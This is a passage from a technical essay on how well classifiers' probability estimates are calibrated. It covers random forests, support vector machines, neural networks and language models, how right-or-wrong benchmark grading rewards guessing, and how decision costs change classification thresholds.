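In the simulation, if a new case has a true probability of 0.7 and a share w of the total weight comes from training cases on its own side of the boundary, the expected estimate is 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.4w. This is 0.54 when w is 0.6 and 0.68 when w is 0.95. Both values are above 0.5, so the label is right if the estimate varies little, as in Friedman's account of over-smoothing.

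The number of candidate features determines w. Olson and Wyner analyse a simplified forest in which a tree splits on a relevant feature whenever one is among the candidates. For a case at one corner of the space, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1, they find approximately

K ≈ M^−(p_S × d_S + p_W × d_W)

M is the number of leaves in each tree. d_S is the total distance between the two cases in the relevant features, and d_W is the total distance in the irrelevant ones. p_S is the chance that a split uses a particular relevant feature, and p_W is the chance that it uses a particular irrelevant one.

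With one relevant feature out of 50, p_S is mtry/50. If mtry is 1, p_S is 0.02, the same as for each irrelevant feature. If mtry is 30, p_S is 0.6 and p_W is only about 0.008. Suppose each tree has 100 leaves and two cases differ by 0.5 in the relevant feature but are otherwise identical. Their proximity is 0.95 when mtry is 1 and 0.25 when mtry is 30. The forest with mtry = 1 therefore gives nearly full weight to cases far across the boundary, while the forest with mtry = 30 gives them little weight.

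Olson and Wyner found a similar result on splice, a real data set of DNA sequences to which they added 50 irrelevant features. The error rate was roughly the same for every mtry above 4. The root mean squared error of the probabilities, measured against the 0-or-1 outcomes, was about 0.22 at mtry = 4 and fell gradually to about 0.1 near mtry = 30. A developer who chose the smallest mtry with a good error rate would get probability estimates with about twice the error of those near mtry = 30.

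Large values of mtry can also give poor probabilities, because the trees become more alike when there are fewer random restrictions. Olson and Wyner give the example of bagged stumps, which are trees with only one split. In their simulation, a single stump would split near zero on the first feature and give leaves with about 30% and 70% positive cases, which are excellent probability estimates. But if nearly all the stumps split there, they vote the same way on each case, and the vote shares are close to 0 and 1. The labels are still the best possible, but the reported probabilities are too extreme by about 0.3.

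### When the trees are usually wrong

If a learner is not order-correct for a case, voting makes its usual mistake nearly certain. Suppose the true probability of the positive class is 0.9 but only 40% of versions predict it. One version is right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A vote among many independent versions almost always picks the negative class, so accuracy falls to about 0.10.

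Voting improves good classifiers but can make poor ones worse. Breiman points out that averaging numerical predictions over training sets cannot do harm, because the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the separate predictions.

The same forest can do both on different cases. For example, the true probabilities in Olson and Wyner's simulation could be 0.1 and 0.6 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. If 60% of the weight again comes from the correct side of the boundary, each tree votes positive only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the time for cases with a true probability of 0.6.

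| True probability of the positive class | Share of trees voting positive | Accuracy of one tree | Accuracy after voting | Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The forest labels every case negative. If the two groups are the same size, voting raises overall accuracy from 57% to 65%, while the Bayes rule would reach 75%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that voting had made the labels less accurate for half of the cases.

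A forest with wide neighbourhoods is therefore safest when the base rate is near 1/2, like the nearest-neighbour method in Friedman's simulations.

### Counting votes or averaging leaves

Instead of counting votes, a forest can average, across its trees, the proportion of positive training cases in the leaf that a new case falls into. If that proportion is 0.7 in every tree, the average is 0.7 but the vote share is 1. With two classes, the usual splitting rules produce the same trees for forests that vote and forests that average, as *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) notes, so the two differ only in how they combine the trees' outputs.

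Breiman's original random forest counts the trees' votes, while the software library scikit-learn averages the class proportions in their leaves. The two methods agree when the trees are fully grown, because every leaf proportion is then 0 or 1. *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) tested scikit-learn forests with default settings and found that on almost all data sets the trees nearly always output exactly 0 or 1. The methods can give different results when a developer limits the depth of the trees or sets a minimum leaf size.

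Breiman found virtually identical error rates for voting and for averaging the trees' probability estimates in all his classification experiments. On the artificial problem with a known Bayes error, he could also compare the averaged estimates with the true probabilities. The average absolute error was 0.189 for a single tree and 0.124 for 25 bagged trees. Averaging improved both the labels and the probabilities, but the probabilities were still off by 12 percentage points on average.

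Some researchers recommend averaging because, under suitable conditions, a forest trained to predict the 0-or-1 outcome as a number should converge to the true probability. Olson and Wyner call this argument too simple. When they repeated their simulation with averaged leaves, the result was qualitatively the same, even with a very large training set. They suspected that the apparent advantage of averaging comes from software defaults, because forests that predict numbers usually consider a third of the features at each split, while forests that vote consider the square root of the number of features.

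The table gives root mean squared errors from some of their comparisons. The error is measured against outcomes for the real data sets, splice and tic, while the true probabilities are known for the two simulated problems. In the circle problem, the probability falls with distance from a centre, and the other problem is exclusive-or.

| Data | Votes, a third of the features | Averages, a third of the features | Votes, square root | Averages, square root |
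|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| Tic | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Circle (simulated) | 0.161 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| Exclusive-or (simulated) | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.229 | 0.213 |

On five of the six real data sets, Olson and Wyner could not distinguish votes from averages when both used the same number of candidate features. The splice results support their view that this setting matters much more than whether the forest votes or averages. The simulated results support it less, because averaging reduced the error about as much as changing the setting did.

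Shaker and Hüllermeier report that Boström (2008) found a trade-off. Forests that counted votes had better Brier scores (the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome), while forests that averaged leaf proportions had better accuracy and AUC. Averaging seemed to pull the estimates towards equal probabilities for all classes. Counting votes rounds each tree's estimate to 0 or 1, which pushes the forest's estimates towards the extremes. Either method can give more accurate probabilities, depending on whether the leaf proportions were already too close to the middle.

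### How well calibrated forests are

Researchers disagree about whether random forests are well calibrated. Olson and Wyner cite earlier comparisons in which forests were typically uncalibrated, but among the best methods after recalibration. Shaker and Hüllermeier report that researchers often claim forests are already well calibrated and that recalibration adds little without a lot of held-out data, and they set out to test these claims.

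One experiment used artificial data with two features and two overlapping classes, so that the true probabilities could be calculated. Among forests with trees limited to 2, 4 or 8 levels, the one with 4 levels had the most accurate probabilities. Shallow trees put cases with different true probabilities into the same leaf, and deep trees estimate each leaf's class proportions from very few cases. Increasing the number of trees from 5 to 50 to 500 made the estimates less noisy.

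Default forests did worst when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. If the classes overlap completely, every true probability is 1/2, and the best tree has no splits. Fully grown trees still split, so each of the forest's estimates depends on a few nearby labels. An average of five independent labels then has a standard deviation of 0.22, so many estimates will be far too extreme. With more features, the trees differed more and the problem shrank.

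In another experiment on artificial data, they tested recalibration methods with held-out sets ranging from 2% to 100% of the training set's size. Even with the largest set, no method brought the estimates as close to the true probabilities as tuning the forest's settings did.

Shaker and Hüllermeier then compared default forests, forests with five times as many trees, forests with tuned settings and forests with recalibrated probabilities on 30 public two-class data sets. The larger forests had the best average rank on accuracy, and recalibration did not improve accuracy significantly. On the Brier score, a statistical test could not separate the default, larger or tuned forests from the best method. On the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies over a set of bins, the test separated the default and larger forests from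 the best method, but not the tuned forest.

The paper concludes that a well-tuned forest matches or beats the recalibration methods. Methods that the test puts in the same group aren't necessarily equally good, since 30 data sets may be too few to detect small differences. But the test gives little reason to prefer recalibration to tuning when tuning is practical.

Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues are more critical in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (2024). They started from a study in which a forest distinguished five types of ovarian tumour almost perfectly on its training data and much less well on new patients, though still about as well as competing models. Their plots of the estimated probabilities had peaks around individual training cases. Where several cases of one type were close together, the peaks merged into a region of high probability.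 Isolated peaks reflected noise, but they did little harm to the ranking of new patients, who rarely fell exactly on those peaks.

They also ran a simulation with 192 combinations of settings, training 1,000 forests for each. They measured calibration with the calibration slope, the factor by which the log-odds of the estimates must be multiplied to match the outcomes. A slope of 1 means the spread is right, below 1 means overconfidence, and above 1 means underconfidence. On new data, the median slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.34. If no other correction is needed, a slope of 0.45 means an estimate of 0.9 should be about 0.73, and a slope of 2.34 means an estimate of 0.7 should be about 0.88.

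Calibration slopes tended to be higher with larger leaves and larger training sets, and they did not approach 1 as the data grew. Forests that were underconfident after training on 200 cases were even more underconfident after training on 4,000. Barreñada and colleagues attribute this to the improvised way forests produce probabilities, and they advise against fully grown trees for estimating risk.

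The forests' median squared error against the true probabilities was only 0.008, or a typical error of about 0.09. In the simulations, 20% of cases were positive, so many true probabilities were low, and even a badly wrong calibration slope may move a low estimate by only a few percentage points. The simulations also used untuned forests, and the true probabilities followed a logistic model, a smooth function that trees can only approximate in steps.

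These results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that tuned forests are hard to improve, and Barreñada and colleagues found that forests with fixed settings can be badly calibrated in either direction. Both found that tree size matters. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) also reports a forest that was better calibrated with restricted trees than with unrestricted ones.

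An untuned forest can still benefit greatly from recalibration. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), two standard methods reduced a forest's expected calibration error from 0.173 to 0.045 and 0.034. The Brier score fell from 0.066 to about 0.03. A Brier score that low means the outcomes were nearly predictable, so the original probabilities were probably too far from 0 and 1. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) uses forests to predict whether new employees will stay for 90 days. It recalibrates the forests separately for each firm because a good ranking of applicants does not guarantee correct probabilities.

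Developers who want good probabilities from a forest need to choose its settings using a score that evaluates probabilities, because the settings barely affect the error rate. When Barreñada and colleagues tuned the minimum leaf size this way on three medical data sets, the best values were 8, 261 and 591 cases. Many software packages use much smaller defaults.

They also warn against checking calibration on the training data. Each training case appears in about 63% of the resampled data sets, and the trees trained on those have nearly always learned its label. The other 37% of trees make less certain predictions, which pull the estimate towards the middle. In the simulation, forests therefore always looked underconfident on their training data, with median slopes between 1.10 and 19.4, and these slopes were almost unrelated to the slopes on new data. The trees that were not trained on a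 case can give a fair estimate for it. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an earlier comparison in which recalibrating with these "out-of-bag" estimates generally worked better than setting aside separate data.

A small correction to the leaf counts can change a forest's probabilities without changing its labels. The Laplace correction adds one imaginary training case of each class to every leaf, so a leaf with a single positive case gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. If every leaf in a forest holds one case, an averaged estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.63 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.37. Every estimate stays on the same side of 1/2, but none can go below 1/3 or above 2/3. Boström found that the correction could harm accuracy, AUC and the Brier score, but a later study by Shaker and Hüllermeier found that it significantly improved the expected calibration error and the log-loss, a score that heavily penalises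 confident mistakes.

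## Support vector machines, neural networks and language models

Support vector machines and neural networks learn a score for each case by minimising a training loss, and the choice of loss determines whether that score has to reflect a probability. Some losses only require the score to be on the right side of the threshold. Others are lowest on average when the model gives the true probability, but networks trained with them have often been badly overconfident.

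### Hinge loss

Developers would like to minimise the number of errors on the training data directly, but for most useful families of classifiers no efficient method can do this. They minimise an easier loss instead. Suppose the classifier gives each case a score s and chooses the positive label when s is above zero. The signed score is s for a positive case and −s for a negative one, so it is above zero when the label is right. The support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, uses the hinge loss:

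hinge loss = max(0, 1 − signed score)

The loss is zero once the score is on the right side by at least 1, and it grows in a straight line below that. For a case with true probability η and a score between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

η × (1 − s) + (1 − η) × (1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1) × s

This is also a straight line, so its lowest point is at one end. The best score is 1 if η is above 1/2 and −1 if η is below 1/2. Scores beyond these limits never lower the expected loss. Cases with η = 0.51 and η = 0.99 therefore have the same best score, although their expected losses at that score are 0.98 and 0.02.

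Other losses behave differently, and *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) compares the best scores under several of them. Its formulas give these values for the three kinds of message in the spam example.

| Links in the message | η(x) | Hinge loss | Squared loss, 2η − 1 | Logistic loss, log of η/(1 − η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | −1 | −0.8 | −2.20 |
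| One | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.41 |
| Several | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.20 |

The scores in all three columns give the right labels. A user could recover η from the squared-loss score by adding 1 and dividing by 2, and from the logistic score by converting log-odds back to a probability. The user couldn't recover η from the hinge score, because messages with η = 0.1 and η = 0.4 have the same score.

As the training data grow, and under reasonable conditions on the method's settings, a support vector machine's output converges to the sign of 2η − 1, so in the limit it contains no information about the probabilities beyond which label is more likely. With limited training data the scores still vary, and developers often fit a logistic curve to convert them to probabilities. In *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe doubted that the support vector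 machine was a good starting point for this, since the variation disappears as the classifier approaches that limit.

A support vector machine benefits from not estimating probabilities, because its final rule depends only on some of the training cases, the support vectors, and so takes less memory and computation. As the training set grows, the share of cases that are support vectors approaches twice the Bayes error, or 44% in the spam example. Replacing the hinge loss with a squared loss makes it possible to estimate probabilities, but then nearly every training case affects the rule. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that relying on only some of the training cases is incompatible with being able to estimate probabilities.

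### Classification-calibrated losses

The theory of these losses uses "calibrated" in another sense. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, restricting the score to the wrong side of zero strictly raises the lowest achievable expected loss. Minimising such a loss therefore leads to the right label. The definition, which the hinge loss satisfies, places no requirement on reported probabilities, so a classifier trained with a classification-calibrated loss need not be calibrated.

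A convex loss, whose graph never curves downwards, is classification-calibrated exactly when it has a single, negative slope at a signed score of zero. The hinge loss meets this condition because its slope there is −1. Bartlett and colleagues also give a reasonable-looking loss that does not meet it. For a signed score m, it is e^(−2m) when m is zero or below and e^(−m) when m is above zero. This loss always falls as the score improves, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero.

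Because of the jump, the best score is zero for every true probability η between 1/3 and 2/3, so the score can't be used to tell which class is more likely. If η is 0.4, for example, moving the score above zero raises the expected loss at a rate of 0.8, and moving it below zero raises it at a rate of 0.2. The best score is also zero at η = 0.6, where the other class is more likely.

The same paper proves that a classifier's excess error is limited by its excess loss, which is how far its average training loss is above the lowest possible value. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss. For a squared loss that ignores signed scores above 1, it is at most the square root of the excess loss. If the excess loss is 0.04, the limit is 4 percentage points for the hinge loss and 20 for the squared loss. So the hinge loss, which gives no probabilities, has the better general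 guarantee for labels. The difference narrows when few cases have true probabilities near 1/2, and if none do, both limits shrink in proportion to the excess loss.

These results assume that the classifier can represent any function of the features and that the loss is taken over the whole population. Both assumptions also matter for the probabilities of neural networks.

### How log-loss can produce overconfidence

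Most neural network classifiers learn by minimising the log-loss, which for one case is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The expected log-loss is lowest when the reported probabilities are the true ones. If the true probability η is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected log-loss of 0.61, while reporting 0.99 gives 1.39. Losses with this property are called proper losses, and Menon and colleagues contrast them with the hinge loss.

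Developers minimise the log-loss on training data, and a large network can fit nearly every training label. For a training case that the network already labels correctly, the log-loss is lowest when it gives that label a probability of 1. Guo and colleagues explained in 2017 that once a network classifies almost all the training cases correctly, it can reduce the log-loss further only by becoming more confident.

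Suppose a two-class network labels every training case and 80% of new cases correctly, and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. Further training squares those odds, which raises the probability to 0.988.

| | Training cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, before and after | 100% | 80% |
| Log-loss at a confidence of 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Log-loss at a confidence of 0.988 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

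The training loss falls by a factor of nearly nine, but on new cases the log-loss gets much worse, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 to 19 percentage points. The error rate does not change, so a developer who monitored only that would miss the problem.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After a scheduled cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, the error rate and log-loss on test images both dropped sharply. The log-loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

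They also compared an older network with a newer one. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an expected calibration error of 4.85% on CIFAR-100, and its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. ResNet, a 110-layer design from 2016, was more accurate but overconfident, with a calibration error of 16.53%. The contrast surprised the researchers because *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* had found in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems.

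Guo and colleagues also varied one property of a network at a time. Calibration error grew with the number of layers and their width. It also grew when they added batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, even though accuracy improved slightly. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, even beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. They described these factors as closely related to miscalibration but did not claim that the factors caused it.

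"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" concluded that a network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". The two goals did compete during training, but a network can achieve both. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number fitted on held-out data, changes no labels, and it reduced a ResNet's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Most of the error was therefore general overconfidence.

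### When minimising log-loss does give calibration

Minimising log-loss can fail to produce calibrated probabilities if the model overfits. It can also fail, even with unlimited data, if the model is too simple to represent those probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the features through a fixed S-shaped curve. The scikit-learn user guide claimed that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it minimises log-loss directly.

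Their example has one feature and two equally common classes. Negative cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and positive cases between −1 and 3. Half of all cases fall in the overlap between −1 and 1, where the true probability of a positive is 1/2. Outside the overlap it is 0 or 1. The S-shaped curve cannot stay flat across the overlap and then jump. The curve with the lowest log-loss gives a probability of about 0.67 where the feature is 0.5 and 0.81 where it is 1, although only half of the cases at 0.5 are positive.

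The labels are still the best possible. The classifier chooses the positive class whenever the feature is above zero, and its 25% error rate equals the Bayes error, because either label is wrong half the time within the overlap. A classifier that always gave a probability of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log-loss would be higher.

Błasiok and colleagues then show that a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its reported probabilities would reduce its expected log-loss. For example, if 60% of the cases that receive 0.8 are positive, replacing 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the loss. They also prove an approximate version for limited adjustments, in which a small possible improvement implies a small calibration error, and vice versa.

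A deep network can represent many such adjustments with a few extra layers, so thorough training should find them. Logistic regression cannot make them. However, the condition concerns the loss on the population, while training reduces the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this explains the overconfidence Guo and colleagues found, because the older networks fitted small data sets almost perfectly and their training loss was therefore a poor guide to their loss on new cases. Newer networks learn from such large data sets that the two losses are nearly the same.

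### Image classifiers after 2017

Later measurements show that the pattern found in 2017 does not always hold. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the earlier networks. One was the Vision Transformer, which processes images with a design borrowed from language models.

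Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, as in 2017. But the differences between families were large enough that a newer design could improve both accuracy and calibration. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family based on ResNet. The researchers suspected that a network's design matters more for calibration than its size.

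One of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that large data sets are responsible. They compared BiT models that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one model's calibration errors were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. This doesn't refute the explanation, because temperature scaling removes the average overconfidence that overfitting would cause, and after the initial training every model trained further on the same ImageNet images. But more data alone did not reduce the errors that remained after scaling.

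In a third study, *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs and three older ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were instead systematically underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt (newer) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

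If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 77% while 86% of its labels were right. One possible cause is the heavy regularisation that developers use to prevent overfitting. Label smoothing, a common form, replaces the target probability of 1 for the recorded class with a lower number such as 0.9. A network that minimises log-loss against these targets should report about 0.9 even when a probability near 1 would be accurate. Training then produces underconfidence, but the predicted labels don't change because the top class stays the same.

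Accuracy has improved across all three studies, while calibration has sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. The newer models' calibration errors were easy to correct on images like those they were trained on. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, so a calibration ranking from ImageNet is a weak guide to other kinds of images.

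Corrections can also fail when the images change. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other defects at five levels of severity. Older models became more overconfident as the images got worse. Newer ones often became better calibrated, because their accuracy fell towards their low confidence. Temperature scaling had already removed this underconfidence, so the scaled models could become overconfident as their accuracy fell. For one newer model, EVA, it increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of Earth-observation images and found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images left one model's calibration error under cloud almost unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after).

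### The probabilities of a language model

A language model writes text one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible options. Users can calculate a confidence level for an answer from these probabilities or ask the model to state one in words. The two confidence levels can differ, and developers use different training methods for each.

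When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with options A, B, C and D, its probabilities for the four letters act as class probabilities. This method is harder to apply to open questions, because one answer can be worded in many ways and any one wording may have a small probability even when the model nearly always gives that answer.

For open questions, a user can ask several times and count how often each answer appears. Like the vote share of a random forest, this share measures only how consistently the model gives an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Here the disagreement was a correct sign that the answers were unreliable. But when they asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model always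 answered 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so at least one wrong answer had a share of 50% or more.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a large body of text by minimising the log-loss. Kalai and colleagues give an argument for calibration at this stage that resembles the one by Błasiok and colleagues. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above some cutoff by the same factor and rescale the total to 1. If the model gives those texts too much or too little probability overall, some factor will lower the log-loss, so training should remove the error. The guarantee is weak because it covers only one cutoff, and a model that gave every text the same probability would also satisfy it.

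Calibration in this sense does not prevent false statements. If the training text provides no way to work out a person's birthday, a calibrated model that has to name a date should spread its probability over all 365 days, and a date drawn from that distribution will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for such facts, which implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should give wrong answers about at least 20% of birthdays. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, but its output then no longer matches the distribution of the training text.

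After pretraining, developers adjust the model to make it more useful, partly through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. In OpenAI's 2023 measurements on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

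Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing has the higher average score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a model might have about the right answer.

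In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can each reliably answer 60. On the other 40, either model's best guess would be right a quarter of the time. The first model answers "I don't know" to those 40, and the second always guesses. The table compares their scores under right-or-wrong grading and under two penalties for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
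|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |

Without a penalty, the model that gives 30 false answers wins. The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

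Some school examinations have used similar penalties. The researchers propose building them into the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of false statements has little influence if the main leaderboards reward guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On some of them, another language model grades the answers and may occasionally accept a wrong one, which slightly increases the advantage of guessing.

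The proof shows which answer scores best, but not why current models confidently make false statements. Developers also use rewards unrelated to benchmarks, and some post-training methods have reduced false statements, such as common misconceptions. To measure how much of the problem comes from grading, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains false confidence. A model could give its best guess and add that it is only 30% sure. If a grader checked only the final answer, that remark would not affect the score. It would lower the score only if the grader counted a hedged answer as no answer, as Kalai and colleagues argue many tests in effect do.

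A single confidence target t tests only whether the model's confidence is on the right side of t, just as zero-one loss tests only which side of 1/2 an estimate falls on. At a target of 0.75, a model that is certain of answers with an 80% chance of being right gets the same score as one that gives them 80% confidence. Varying the target from question to question would test more levels of confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that answering whenever the probability of being right is above the target is the best policy for every stated target.

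### Rewards for answers and rewards for confidence

Training a model with right-or-wrong rewards also changes the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Suppose four possible answers have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a pretrained model assigns them exactly these probabilities. If it samples answers in those proportions, its average reward is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.30. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.40. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, although that answer is wrong 60% of the time.

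The highest reward goes to a model that puts all its probability on the top answer, whether that answer's chance of being right is 0.4 or 0.99. Like the hinge loss, the reward depends only on which answer comes first. In the 0.4 case, accuracy rises from 30% to 40%, but the model becomes certain of an answer that is wrong 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning could have produced the change in GPT-4 in this way, but this is not established, because OpenAI trained that model largely on people's preferences between responses instead of on an answer key.

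The confidence that a model states in words is free to drift for a different reason. If the reward depends only on the answer, "I am 95% sure" and "I am 40% sure" earn the same amount. A developer can change this by asking for a stated confidence c with every answer and subtracting a penalty:

reward = r − (c − r)²

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is smallest when c equals p. With p = 0.4, stating 0.4 gives an average reward of 0.16, and stating 0.9 gives −0.09.

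In principle, this reward does not sacrifice accuracy. When the stated confidence is honest, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The best policy is therefore to give that answer and state its actual chance of being right. Users can then apply any threshold to the stated confidence, so the developer doesn't have to choose a target or teach the model when to abstain. In practice, how well the reward works depends on how well the model can tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

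### Has calibration improved along with accuracy?

Higher scores on right-or-wrong benchmarks don't show that a language model is better calibrated. The comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning measures calibration directly, but it covers only one model from 2023 and one question format, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Calibration error can fall simply because a model gets more answers right. Suppose an older model answers 40% of the questions on a hard test correctly, a newer one answers 70% correctly, and both always report 95% confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 55 to 25 percentage points, but the newer model's confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers, so users can't use it to decide which answers to check.

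## When costs or base rates change

The argument that only the top class has to be right assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. But missing a tumour usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, and hiding a job offer in the spam folder does more harm than letting an advertisement through. When the harms differ, the classifier has to compare its estimate with a threshold other than 1/2, and an estimate on the right side of 1/2 may be on the wrong side of the new threshold.

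### The cost threshold

Suppose that choosing the positive label means acting, for example by treating a patient or hiding a message. A false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a case with true probability η, acting costs (1 − η) × F on average and not acting costs η × M. Acting is at least as good when (1 − η) × F ≤ η × M, which rearranges to

η ≥ t, where t = F / (F + M)

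Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, generalizes the threshold to cases where correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. F is then how much more it costs to act on a negative case than not to act, and M is how much more it costs not to act on a positive case than to act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, and is 1/2 when they are equal.

If a false alarm costs 9 and a miss costs 1, the threshold for acting is 0.9. In the earlier example, the true probability is 0.51 but the estimate is 0.99, so the classifier acts. Acting costs 0.49 × 9 = 4.41 on average, while not acting would cost 0.51. A user who trusted the estimate would expect acting to cost only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

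Subtracting one average cost from the other gives the price of a wrong decision:

extra cost = (F + M) × |η − t|

In the example, this is 10 × 0.39 = 3.90. With F = M = 1, the formula becomes |2η − 1|, the extra expected loss from choosing the wrong label under zero-one loss.

The table shows each of four spam filters' total cost for 1,000 messages under three sets of costs. The first filter reports the true probabilities. The other three distort them without changing any label at a threshold of 1/2.

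| Estimates for no links, one link, several links | Miss costs 4, false alarm 1 (t = 0.2) | Both cost 1 (t = 0.5) | Miss costs 1, false alarm 4 (t = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | 420 | 220 | 280 |
| Odds squared: 0.01, 0.31, 0.99 | 420 | 220 | 280 |
| Moved towards 1/2: 0.46, 0.49, 0.54 | 620 | 220 | 380 |
| Rounded: 0, 0, 1 | 820 | 220 | 280 |

The four filters have the same error rate, but when a miss costs 4, the worst filter costs almost twice as much as the best. The filter with squared odds does as well as the true probabilities because its errors in probability never move a message across 0.2 or 0.8. At a threshold of 0.35, that filter would mislabel one-link messages.

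Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card transaction of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent transaction costs x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud is at least (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

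| Transaction | Refuse if the probability of fraud is at least |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.40 |
| $100 | 0.15 |
| $1,000 | 0.04 |
| $10,000 | 0.02 |

A $1,000 transaction with a 5% chance of fraud is very likely legitimate, but the bank should refuse it. If the classifier reports 2% instead, the bank approves it and loses an extra $13 on average. Under zero-one loss, which counts all mistakes equally, the same three-point error would not change the decision.

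### When miscalibration costs money

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculate how much a user loses by basing decisions on wrong probabilities. They call this loss regret. Measured in costs, it is the extra average cost compared with the best possible decisions.

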